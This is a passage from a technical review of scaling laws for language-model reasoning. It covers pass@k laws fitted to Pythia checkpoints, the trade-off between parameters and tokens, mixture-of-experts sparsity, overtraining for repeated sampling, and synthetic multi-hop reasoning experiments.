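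In total, they collected about 900 million samples. They estimate that sampling for GSM8K took over 81,000 GPU-hours and $112,000, but the calculation seems to contain a misplaced decimal point. At the speeds they list, 32,000 samples per problem would take about 8,100 GPU-hours and cost about $11,000.

Their first law uses only pre-training compute C:

−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀/C^α

The second uses parameters N and tokens D:

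−log(pass@k) = E₀ + N₀/N^β + D₀/D^γ

The third uses G, the probability that the model gives to a worked reference solution, averaged over the problems:

−log(pass@k) = E₀ + K₀ × (−log G)^κ

The constants are fitted separately for each law and each k. Unlike OpenAI, Schaeffer and colleagues average the success rates before taking the logarithm, so they can include unsolved problems as long as the model solves some others. The table gives the results for the compute law. The third column is e^(−E₀), the highest pass rate the law allows even with unlimited compute. The last column shows how many times smaller −log(pass@k) − E₀ becomes when compute increases tenfold.

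| Benchmark and attempts | E₀ | Highest pass rate | α | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, k = 1 | about 2 | 14% | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| GSM8K, k = 10,000 | 0 | 100% | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| MATH, k = 10,000 | 0.45 | 64% | 0.58 | 3.8 |

On GSM8K, E₀ falls to practically zero by about k = 100, and α rises steadily with k. More compute therefore has a larger proportional effect on −log(pass@k) when the model has more attempts. For example, if pass@10,000 is 50 per cent, the law predicts 75 per cent with ten times the compute. A model needs only one correct answer in 10,000 attempts to pass at that k, so a faster gain in pass@10,000 isn't the same as a faster gain in reliable reasoning.

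Krajewski and colleagues found a similar interaction between compute and attempts in their own, newer models. Their law for HumanEval is

log(−log Q) = a + b log C + c log k + d (log C)(log k),

where Q is pass@k and a, b, c and d are fitted constants. The last term makes the effect of compute depend on k. They fitted the law to runs below 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs with up to 32 attempts, and its predictions for the remaining data were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, or 7.9 per cent of the true values.

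The ceilings in the table probably reflect Pythia's training text more than the difficulty of the problems, so they should not be taken literally. Krajewski and colleagues' base models solved more than half of GSM8K on the first attempt, with less than twice the compute of the largest Pythia model. On MATH, the Llama 3 model that Brown and colleagues tested reached 98 per cent with the same number of attempts as the Pythia models, although Schaeffer and colleagues interpret the positive E₀ as a sign that the benchmark is hard.

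### How well the three laws predicted

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the laws on past data, which is called backtesting. Their target was the 12-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens of training, which took 2.2 × 10²² FLOPs. They fitted each law only to checkpoints that had used less compute, and gradually raised the compute limit.

At k = 1 and k = 100, the compute law's forecasts on GSM8K became reliable once the fit included checkpoints with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. At k = 10,000, the fit needed checkpoints with at least about a thirtieth. When the fit used only checkpoints with less compute than this, both the forecasts and the fitted constants were unstable. The parameters-and-tokens law fitted the full set of checkpoints more closely than the compute law, but it had comparatively large errors on the checkpoints trained with the most compute and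 did not predict the target much better.

At small k, the compute law's error levelled off at about 10 per cent of −log(pass@k). For a true pass rate of 2 per cent, that means a forecast between 1.4 and 3.0 per cent. At k = 10,000 the relative errors were larger, partly because −log(pass@k) is close to zero when a model solves nearly everything. The measurements are also noisier at this k. For a single problem, one success in 32,768 samples raises the estimated pass@10,000 from zero to 31 per cent.

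The reference-solution law had the most stable constants on GSM8K. They were already close to their final values when the fit used only checkpoints trained with about five orders of magnitude less compute than the target. Overall, its forecasts were no more accurate than those of the other laws. They were slightly better at small k and slightly worse at large k. A fitted curve can stay the same as more data is added and still predict the target inaccurately.

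The advantage disappeared on MATH, where the exponent κ was stable over only about two orders of magnitude, while the compute law's α was stable over three. Schaeffer and colleagues don't know why the two benchmarks differ. The third law also requires the probability that the target model assigns to the reference solutions. A developer who hasn't trained the target yet would have to forecast that probability first, which brings back the two-stage problem.

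The choice of reference text also affects how useful the loss is for prediction. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, was noisy and tended to fall as training continued, while larger models improved. The small model's loss on suitable reference solutions fell smoothly. Solutions with unusual formatting or stock phrases gave a worse signal, because such text is rare in pre-training data. Koh, Suk and colleagues therefore used reasoning written by a much stronger model, and gave more weight to the tokens that model was most confident about.

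With this measure, scores from the 1-billion-parameter model predicted those of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters with an average error of about 1.3 to 1.5 points across six benchmarks. But fitting the curve required some of the larger model's scores, and the curve was tested on other checkpoints from the same training run. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted on one training set also had a low error when applied to a second.

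### The compute law as a best case

The first two laws are mathematically related. Suppose the parameters-and-tokens law is correct and a developer has C FLOPs to spend, so that ND = C/6. The law has the same form as the Chinchilla formula, so the best model size follows in the same way and grows as C^(γ/(β+γ)). Putting this back into the law makes both terms proportional to C^(−α), where

α = βγ/(β + γ).

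The result is the compute law, with the same E₀. It therefore describes the best pass rate available at each compute budget, which is the envelope of the parameters-and-tokens law. Gadre and colleagues had already derived this relation for the loss, and Schaeffer and colleagues extended it to pass@k. Because β and γ change with k, the best model size may depend on how many attempts the model gets.

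If a model has r times the best number of parameters for its compute budget, the part of −log(pass@k) above E₀ is larger than it needs to be by a factor of

Φ = (γ r^(−β) + β r^γ) / (β + γ).

The result is only as good as what an optimal model would achieve with a fraction Φ^(−1/α) of the compute. The table shows this fraction for made-up exponents β = γ = 0.5, which give α = 0.25.

| Model size relative to the best | Tokens per parameter relative to the best | Φ | Effective compute |
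|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 1.06 | 79% |
| 1/4 | 16 | 1.25 | 41% |
| 1/10 | 100 | 1.74 | 11% |

Small mistakes waste little compute, but large ones waste most of it. If β and γ differ, keeping tokens per parameter constant also wastes a growing share of compute as C increases, because the exponent on C falls to half the smaller of β and γ. For example, with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.6, the exponent falls from 0.24 to 0.20.

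The proof doesn't explain why the compute law fits the Pythia results, because those models did not follow the best split. After 300 billion tokens, the largest had seen 25 tokens per parameter and the smallest over 21,000. Schaeffer and colleagues dropped the most extreme checkpoints, but many of the rest were probably still far from the best split. The two laws should have the same E₀, yet for GSM8K at k = 1 the fitted value was about 2 for the compute law and 3.87 for the other. The second value implies that no Pythia-like model could solve more than about 2 per cent of the problems on the first attempt. Neither value seems to be a reliable estimate of a real limit.

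### Pythia as a test case

Schaeffer and colleagues chose the Pythia models because they knew of no other public family with enough checkpoints at known token counts over such a wide range of compute. The Pythia models are old and weak at mathematics, so the results for one attempt come from models that nearly always fail. Most of the checkpoints also come from the middle of a training run, before the learning rate had finished falling, a weakness shared with Kaplan and colleagues' study. The study used only 128 problems from each benchmark, so a pass rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 4 percentage points as an estimate for the full benchmark.

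All the Pythia models are base models, and post-training may change the relation between scale and pass@k. In experiments with chess puzzles, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning raised pass@1 substantially but barely changed pass@16 in the larger models, where additional pre-training often helped more.

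## More parameters or more tokens at the same compute

The Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss on general text. The best ratio could be different for a reasoning test or for a model that will answer billions of questions.

### How a fixed-compute comparison works

In a fixed-compute comparison (papers call it isoFLOP), researchers train several models with the same compute C but different numbers of parameters N. Since C is about 6ND, choosing N also sets the number of tokens D. For example, 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs is enough to train any one of these models:

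| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 25 billion | 625 |
| 220 million | 4.5 billion | 21 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 |

At a fixed compute budget C, the smallest model has too few parameters to make good use of its text, and the largest is trained on too little text. A plot of the loss against the logarithm of the parameter count N is therefore U-shaped. Researchers fit a parabola to the points, and its lowest point gives the best N for that budget. The best number of training tokens D is then C/(6N). They repeat this at other budgets and fit a power law through the lowest points. They can then extend the power law to larger budgets.

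The method works with the loss on any text, including the answers to a set of questions. Researchers can therefore score the same models on many tests and see whether the model size with the lowest loss at a given compute changes from test to test.

### Knowledge and code

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, compared more parameters with more tokens at nine compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, using models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. They used 19 datasets, nine of factual questions and ten of code, and measured the loss on the correct answer rather than accuracy. They formed their hypotheses on nine of the datasets and checked them on the other ten.

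They compared their results with the best model sizes from Meta's scaling law for Llama 3, which describes the loss on general text. Every knowledge dataset did best with more parameters than this law gives, and every code dataset did best with fewer parameters and more tokens. On SWE-bench, which is based on real software projects, the lowest loss at the two smallest compute budgets lay outside the range of models they trained, so they left it out of the averages.

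The training text could have caused this difference, because about 58 per cent of the documents were rich in facts and only 20 per cent contained code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the share of factual text from 22 to 85 per cent and the share of code from 11 to over 80 per cent, training 16 models on each mix at the smallest compute budget. A larger share of relevant text raised the best model size for both skills. But when factual text made up the same share of one mix as code did of another, factual questions still needed more parameters than code. The best size for factual questions also rose faster as the share of factual text grew. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, so a model needs more parameters to store them. The two skills had the same best size only when the training text contained about twice as much code as factual text.

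The recommended model size depends on the validation text, on which developers measure the loss. Roberts and colleagues compared two validation samples of web text with one of code. At the smallest compute budget, the best parameter counts differed by almost 50 per cent for some training mixes and by just over 30 per cent for the standard mix. At the three largest budgets, the difference for the standard mix was still more than 10 per cent.

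But errors of this size waste little compute. According to the Chinchilla formula with the corrected constants, training a model that is 50 per cent too large wastes about 6 per cent of the compute, and training one that is 10 per cent too large wastes about 0.3 per cent. The curve may be steeper for a single skill than for general text, but such a small preference for more tokens would hardly change a developer's plans.

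It is also unclear how far the result applies to reasoning. Roberts and colleagues used code as a stand-in to avoid defining reasoning, and they acknowledge that other kinds of reasoning may behave differently. They also removed the reasoning subjects from MMLU, so none of their datasets tests mathematics or logic directly. The loss on a reference program is averaged over all its tokens, many of which are routine syntax that a model can predict well without being able to work out the algorithm. Code also requires some memorisation. Benchmarks that cover many programming languages needed more parameters than those that cover only Python, perhaps because the rarer languages are harder to learn from little text.

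### Total or active parameters

In a dense model, extra parameters add both storage and computation per token, so you can't tell from a fixed-compute comparison which of the two helps. Mixture-of-experts models separate them, since extra experts add storage but, as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes, almost no computation. Sparsity is the share of experts the model doesn't use for each token, so a model with 2 of 64 experts active has a sparsity of 97 per cent.

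Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, argued that memorisation depends on total parameters and reasoning on active ones. They supported this partly with a proof about a one-layer transformer that must decide whether a two-step path connects two points in a graph. Attention gathers the information about the graph into a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width, and an expert then processes that list. If the list is too short to hold the information the answer depends on, adding experts doesn't help. A dense model with the same total parameters can be wider, so its list can be longer. For example, a dense model of width 1,000 has roughly as many parameters as a model with 64 experts and a width of 125.

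Adding experts to a model helps it memorise, because each expert can store a different part of the data. To memorise arbitrary labels for n examples of dimension m, a dense model needs roughly n parameters, while a mixture-of-experts model can do it with roughly √(nm) active parameters. For a million examples of dimension 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the dense model needs a million parameters and the mixture-of-experts model can use 10,000 active ones.

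Jelassi and colleagues trained small models on two artificial tasks. In the first, the models memorised a phone book, and the size of the largest book they could recall with 90 per cent accuracy depended on their total parameters. A model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model ten times that size. In the second, the models had to find the shortest path through new graphs of 50 points, and accuracy depended mainly on active parameters. Extra experts helped little.

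Jelassi and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary or mathematical text. Mixture-of-experts models matched dense models of the same total size on factual questions but did worse on common sense and mathematics. However, a dense model of the same total size uses far more compute, so it ought to do better. Among models with the same validation loss, the two designs did about equally well on reasoning, and the mixture-of-experts models did better on facts. This is evidence that experts help memorisation more than reasoning, but not that they harm reasoning.

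*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) varied model size and sparsity while holding total training compute fixed, at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOPs. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. As sparsity increased, the best total parameter count rose and the best active parameter count fell, so the same compute could cover more training tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same three trends in its own runs, with a slightly different definition of sparsity.

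Two findings limit the case for extreme sparsity. First, the best sparsity is lower if memory caps the total parameter count. For models with up to about 500 million parameters, a dense design was best at most compute budgets. Second, Abnar and colleagues' formula for the loss explained 99 per cent of the variation in the data used to fit it, but only 68 per cent among models with 98 per cent sparsity, which they had left out of the fit.

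Models with the same loss had about the same accuracy on most tasks, regardless of sparsity, but denser models did slightly better on reading comprehension. Abnar and colleagues suspected that sparse models do too little computation per token for such tasks and that writing out more steps might make up for it. To test this, they gave GSM8K problems to publicly released Qwen1.5 models and varied the length of the answers. Longer answers helped every model, and the one mixture-of-experts model gained more per word than dense models with similar active parameter counts. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single mixture-of-experts model, whose larger total parameter count could also explain the gain.

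### The best sparsity for mathematics

The clearest evidence that sparsity can harm reasoning comes from Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active, on the same 125 billion tokens. A quarter of the text was mathematics. Adding experts always lowered the training loss, and it also improved scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag. But scores on GSM8K and a harder variant, GSM-Plus, first improved and then got worse as experts were added.

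Two quantities seemed to matter for mathematics:

- **Training tokens per total parameter.** Accuracy peaked near 20, which for 125 billion tokens means about 6 billion total parameters. It fell on both sides of the peak, whereas factual recall kept improving as parameters were added.
- **Active experts.** With the same training loss, or the same number of tokens per total parameter, models that used more experts per token did better at mathematics. When few parameters were active, extra sparsity still helped. When many were active, denser models won.

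The pattern persisted when Nakamura and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem and took the most common one, and also after reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training problems. Both methods raised scores, but neither made up for having too many experts. In a separate set of models trained mostly on Python code, the best sparsity for HumanEval and MBPP, another test of short programs, shifted in the same way.

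The results are hard to interpret because every model read the same number of tokens. Models with more active parameters therefore used more training compute, and models with more experts had less text for each expert. Nakamura and colleagues accept that the best design for reasoning might be sparser with more text. Overfitting could be part of the problem, since Jelassi and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models had a larger gap in performance between training and test problems in mathematics. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that such models also overfit more to repeated data, and the coding models in Nakamura and colleagues' study read their Python text four times.

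Measuring mathematics scores at fixed training compute while varying total parameters, active parameters and tokens together would settle the question, but none of these three studies did this. Abnar and colleagues varied all three, but the tasks they list for their own models include no mathematics. The other two studies tested mathematics but kept the number of tokens fixed. Treating 20 tokens per total parameter as a rule for large models would therefore be premature. Some recent open-weight models were trained on more tokens per total parameter than that, and others on fewer.

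### Planning for use

All these comparisons leave out the compute that a model uses in service. To include it, *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* turns the Chinchilla problem round. It fixes the loss that the model has to reach and minimises the total compute,

6ND + 2NU,

where U is again the number of tokens the model will process in use.

Take a model with 13 billion parameters that will process 2 trillion tokens in use. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a model with 7 billion parameters can reach the same loss if it trains on 2.2 times as much text:

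| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 260 billion | 577 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 82 |
| Training compute (FLOPs) | 2.0 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²² |
| Compute in use (FLOPs) | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Total (FLOPs) | 7.2 × 10²² | 5.2 × 10²² |

The smaller model takes 19 per cent more compute to train but saves 28 per cent overall. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* used the original constants and found a 17 per cent saving for the same pair. In another example from the paper, a developer who expects 10 trillion tokens of use replaces a 30-billion-parameter model with a 13.6-billion-parameter one, trains it on 2.84 times as much text and saves 28 per cent. If use is small compared with training, the Chinchilla split is still close to the best.

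The method treats two models with the same loss as equally good. That assumption seems reasonable for the average score over many tasks, which followed the loss closely in the paper's experiments. It is less safe for reasoning alone, since Nakamura and colleagues found different mathematics scores at the same loss, although they compared mixture-of-experts models.

### Small models with many attempts

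The calculation also assumes that the model answers each question once. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (April 2026) allows for repeated attempts. It separately limits training compute, 6ND, and sampling compute, 2Nk, where k is the number of attempts. The sampling limit is per generated token, so it assumes that small and large models give equally long answers. If the sampling limit is S, a model gets k = S/(2N) attempts, so halving its size doubles the number of attempts.

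The study's first law adds a term for attempts to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the average of −log(pass@k), and the other letters are fitted constants. Replacing k with S/2N turns the last term into G(2N/S)^γ, which grows with N. At fixed training compute, a larger model therefore gets both less training text and fewer attempts, so the best size is smaller than under the Chinchilla law. The second law predicts pass@k itself from a distribution of success rates across questions, because the average rate alone would overestimate it.

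The researchers fitted both laws to 106 checkpoints with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Of these, 85 came from Porian and colleagues' experiments, and the researchers trained the other 21 themselves with far more tokens per parameter. Under both laws, the optimal model is much smaller and trained on much more text than under the Chinchilla law. When fitted only to the 85 older checkpoints, the first law had a relative error of 2.8 per cent on the new ones, and the second had 8.4 per cent.

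Two real checkpoints were each trained with 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The larger has 901 million parameters and was trained on 4.7 billion tokens, or about 5 per parameter. The smaller has 37 million parameters and was trained on 115 billion tokens, or about 3,100 per parameter. A sampling limit of 2 × 10⁹ FLOPs allows the large model 1.1 attempts (the formula allows fractions) and the small one 27. On a set of simple arithmetic questions, the small model's pass rate was 57.9 per cent and the large one's was 18.4 per cent. If all the questions were equally hard, each attempt would succeed about 3 per cent of the time for the small model and 17 per cent for the large one. The small model would then have the higher pass rate because it gets 24 times as many attempts, even though each is only about a fifth as likely to succeed.

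The table gives the pass rates for all eight tasks, with the model's parameter count in brackets. The last column shows the models the study calls Chinchilla-optimal.

| Task | Best overtrained model | Chinchilla-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| OpenBookQA | 1.4% (37 million) | 0.3% (901 million) |
| SciQ | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
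| ARC-Easy | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Simple arithmetic | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Everyday causes | 8.1% (37 million) | 1.4% (901 million) |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37 million) | 1.1% (901 million) |

The overtrained model scored higher on every task, but the tasks are very simple. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions for the last four. In one arithmetic question, someone has 5 toys and gives away 2. The prompt includes the steps up to "5 minus 2 equals", so the model only has to fill in the final number. The scores on the science tests are tiny because the researchers calculated them from the probability of the exact answer text, without showing the model a list of options.

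The advantage may not carry over to hard problems. When successes are rare, pass@k is roughly k times the success rate per attempt, so a model 24 times smaller wins only if its success rate is more than a twenty-fourth of the larger model's. Hu, Liu and colleagues' law for success rates, p = e^(−c/N^α), implies that the smaller model's success rate falls relative to the larger model's as problems get harder. With a made-up α of 0.3, and ignoring the smaller model's extra training text, the smaller model would lose on any problem that the larger one solves in less than about 14 per cent of attempts.

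*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* studies only models with fewer than a billion parameters but extends its recommendations to training runs of 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 400,000 times its largest budget. The first law also assumes that extra attempts bring the same gain whatever the model's size and training, whereas Krajewski and colleagues needed an interaction term between compute and attempts on HumanEval. Like any gain in pass@k, the advantage is useful mainly where a program can check the answers.

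### Are overtrained models harder to fine-tune?

Heavy overtraining may also cause harm that appears only after post-training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after instruction training, the 3-trillion-token version did about 2 per cent worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version on several standard benchmarks, including ARC. It performed roughly as well as a model pre-trained on half as much text. OLMo-2-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, against roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B.

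The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run, so they differed in learning rate as well as token count. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in each run. They then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and beyond a certain point the extra damage outweighed the benefit of the extra training. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

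They explain the effect with a simplified linear network that learns one feature of the data at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the error by σ², but noise in the parameters then adds an error of about 2dγ²σ, where d is the network's width and γ² is the variance of the noise. Learning a feature therefore increases the total error when σ is below 2dγ². Since later features are weaker, a network trained for long enough eventually learns features that increase its error.

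Tuning the learning rate for each model, as a developer normally would, made the harm more selective. Long pre-training eventually made the small models worse at predicting general web text after fine-tuning on GSM8K or Python code, but their loss on the mathematics or code itself did not worsen in the same way. On two classification tasks, performance on the fine-tuned task did get worse. Overtraining may therefore damage a model's general abilities more than the skill it is being taught.

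*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* answers the objection by fine-tuning its own checkpoints on the training questions of ARC-Easy, SciQ and OpenBookQA. The best number of tokens per parameter fell somewhat, as Springer and colleagues' results would suggest, but stayed far above the Chinchilla ratio. Small overtrained models still did best on all three tests under the same sampling limit. On SciQ, for example, when the training loss covered only the answers, the best overtrained model scored 66.8 per cent and the Chinchilla-optimal model 57.6 per cent.

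This reply is only partial, because the researchers tested each model only on the task it had just been fine-tuned for, and not on its other abilities, where Springer and colleagues saw much of the harm. The two studies also made different comparisons. Springer and colleagues trained a model of fixed size on more text, and so with more compute, while the 2026 study compared small and large models with equal training compute. An overtrained model can be harder to fine-tune and still be the better choice when it gets 20 times as many attempts. Neither study used reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on to train reasoning models.

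## Experiments in artificial worlds: knowledge graphs, multi-step facts and chess

Ordinary benchmarks test reasoning and recall together, and researchers can't search trillions of tokens to check whether an answer was in a model's training data. Some therefore train small models from scratch on artificial data, such as facts about invented people. Because they know everything in the training data, they can test the model on answers that don't appear there but follow from it. They can also change one property of the data at a time, such as the number of steps a question requires. But artificial data lacks most of the variety of real text, so the results may not apply to models trained on real text.

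### Filling gaps in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a list of facts that each link two entities through a relation, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, trained models on graphs with some links missing and tested whether the models could infer them. Suppose a graph states that Ann is a parent of Ben and Ben is a parent of Carl, but not that Ann is a grandparent of Carl. A model can infer the missing link if it has learned the rule from other families for which the graph lists all three links. In the test, the model chooses from ten options without writing out any steps. Random guessing would score 10 per cent.

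The first experiments used FB15K-237, a real knowledge graph with 310,116 facts about 14,505 entities, and models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The training loss fell steadily as model size increased. After long training, though, the loss on the missing facts followed a U-shaped curve, first falling with model size and then rising. The curve appeared both when the facts were written as English sentences and when they were written as strings of random identity numbers, but it was much cleaner with the numbers.

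Overfitting causes the rise. A large model trained for too long fits the listed facts more closely and gets worse at inferring the others. If training stops at the best moment, a larger model can do as well as the best smaller one, but no better. Wang and colleagues therefore define the optimal size as the size of the smallest model that reaches the lowest test loss at its best checkpoint. They prove that this size settles at a fixed value as training gets longer, but the proof assumes that every smaller model stays clearly worse however long it trains.

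To find out what determines the optimal model size, they generated artificial graphs from random rules of two to four steps, with new entities more likely to link to those that already had many links. The optimal size rose with the number of facts, entities and kinds of relation, but the number of rules hardly affected it.

### Graph search entropy

Wang and colleagues combined these effects into one measure, graph search entropy, which describes how unpredictable a random walk along the links is:

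H(G) = N_e × (log₂ λ + H_r)

N_e is the number of entities. The adjacency matrix has a 1 for each pair of linked entities and a 0 for every other pair, and λ is its largest eigenvalue. Log₂ λ is the highest possible average uncertainty, in bits per step, about which entity comes next. H_r is the average uncertainty about which relation the walk follows.

In a made-up family of three, Ann is Ben's parent and Ben is Carl's, and a walk can follow links in both directions. From Ann or Carl, the walk can only go to Ben. From Ben, it can go to either Ann or Carl, which is one bit of uncertainty. The walk is at Ben half the time, so the average is 0.5 bits per step. The two possible steps from Ben also follow different relations ("child of" and "parent of"), so H_r is 0.5 as well, and the total is 3 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 3 bits. The table compares this family with two others.

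| Family | λ | log₂ λ | H_r | H(G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is Ben's parent, Ben is Carl's parent | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 bits |
| Ann is the parent of both Ben and Carl | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 bits |
| As in the first row, plus the link from grandparent to grandchild | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 bits |

In the second family, both steps from Ann follow the same relation, so the relation adds no uncertainty. In the third, everyone has two possible next steps with different relations.

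Across the artificial graphs, the optimal model size grew roughly linearly with graph search entropy, which explained 85 per cent of the variation. Each extra bit of entropy raised the optimal size by about 124 parameters, which is equivalent to 0.008 bits per parameter. At that rate, the optimal model for a graph with 10,000 entities and 10 bits per entity would have about 12 million parameters. The fitted line came very close to the optimal size for FB15K-237, which was not used in the fit.

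Their proof of the linear relation is mostly about storage. Random identity numbers share no meaning, so a model has to store separate information about each entity, and each parameter can hold only a limited amount. To show that a model of about this size is also large enough, they construct a one-layer transformer that stores a compressed list of likely answers for each entity. This transformer looks up answers instead of following links, so the proof gives little information about how a model learns to infer.

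Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found that models can memorise about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, 250 times the figure for inference. The two studies measure information differently, so this ratio doesn't show that reasoning takes 250 times as many parameters as recall. Graph search entropy can also count the same uncertainty twice. In the first family above, knowing the next person tells you the relation, but the formula adds a term for each.

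The figure of 0.008 shouldn't be used to size a real model, and Wang and colleagues say that their results don't apply directly to training on large text collections. Real names and words share meanings, which lets a model store facts more compactly. The U-shape also depends on heavy repetition. In these experiments, the models trained for 10,000 steps of 1,024 facts each on graphs of at most 100,000 facts, so they went through each graph at least 100 times. Large language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times. A more plausible lesson for real models is that extra parameters stop helping once a model has learned everything a fixed body of facts can teach it.

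### More steps require more data and more layers

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how the amount of training data a model needs grows with the number of reasoning steps. They invented 500 people with 20 relations each, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model on all these facts and on some of the possible questions about them, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", then tested it on the remaining questions. The model had to give the answer as its next word.

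The table shows how many training questions the model needed to score above 80 per cent. For two-step questions, 20,000 was the smallest number tested, so fewer might have been enough.

| Steps | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

The model scored 6 per cent with 1 million four-step questions and 100 per cent with 2 million. Yao and colleagues describe the growth in the number of questions needed as exponential. Three points can't establish the exact shape, but the number grew similarly in a smaller set of 250 people, from 4,000 to 20,000 to 80,000.

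The cause seems to be the number of possible combinations of relations rather than the number of facts in each chain. When every four-step question began with the same two relations, 20,000 training questions were enough.

On the smaller set, larger models, with up to about 770 million parameters, needed as many questions as the 12-layer model. Presenting the questions in order of difficulty greatly reduced the number needed. A model that trained first on two-step questions, then added three-step ones and finally four-step ones, needed 100,000 four-step questions and 132,000 easier ones, instead of 2 million four-step questions. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start gave only modest gains.

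Depth also affected accuracy. The next table shows accuracy in per cent on the smaller set, for models trained on enough questions for a 12-layer model to succeed.

| Layers | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 13 | 25 |
| 3 | 96 | 55 | 38 |
| 4 | 97 | 100 | 83 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

To see why, Yao and colleagues replaced the 12-layer model's internal state at one layer with its state from a question that differed in one intermediate person. Changing the first person in the chain had the most effect in the first layer, and changing the second had the most effect in the second and third layers. The model looked up each person in turn in successive layers, so a longer chain needed more layers.

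They also prove a lower bound on the number of layers, under the assumption that the model's attention pattern doesn't depend on the person in the question:

layers ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here k is the number of steps, p is the number of bits per number, d is the model's width and H is the number of attention heads. For a model with a width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound doesn't require even a second layer until a question has over a million steps. The evidence that depth matters in practice comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

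These limits apply when a model answers in a single pass. A model that writes out its steps can look up one fact, write down the result and start the next step from the first layer again. The results are therefore more relevant to inferences a model must make without writing them out, including those within each written step, than to its final score on a long mathematics problem.

### Facts that the model has never seen combined

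Everyone in Yao and colleagues' test questions also appeared in many training questions. With 20,000 two-step training questions about 100 people, the model had seen about half of the 400 possible questions about each person. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested a model on questions about people for whom it had seen no combined facts.

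Karmim and colleagues wrote short biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and split the people into two halves with no links between them. They trained every model on all the biographies. They also trained most of the models on combined facts about only one half, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". They then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the people in that half.

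A model pre-trained without combined facts answered 97 per cent of questions about single facts but only about 1 per cent of two-step questions. When pre-training included combined facts about half of the people, the model answered up to 76 per cent of two-step questions about people in that half whose questions were not in the fine-tuning data. For the other half, it answered only 1 or 2 per cent in all nine versions of the experiment. Some versions also made the model lose single facts about those people, but this doesn't explain the failure, because the model also failed when it could recall both facts.

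Even the 76 per cent may be mostly recall, since the combined facts in the pre-training data could directly state the answers to the test questions. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at about 1 per cent for every model. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

Model size made no difference here either. Without combined facts, models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters all scored about 1 per cent on two-step questions about the uncovered half. The models had gone through their basic biographies about 650 times, so too little training is unlikely to explain the low scores.

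The implications for real pre-training are less clear. Web pages often mention related facts together, which could teach a model to combine them even if nobody designs the data for that purpose. Karmim and colleagues leave that question open. They also used only two relations between people, whereas real text contains thousands. Both multi-step studies suggest that the content of the extra tokens matters more than their number. If more text helps a model reason without writing out its steps, it probably does so partly by showing facts in more combinations.

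### Chess from pre-training to reinforcement learning

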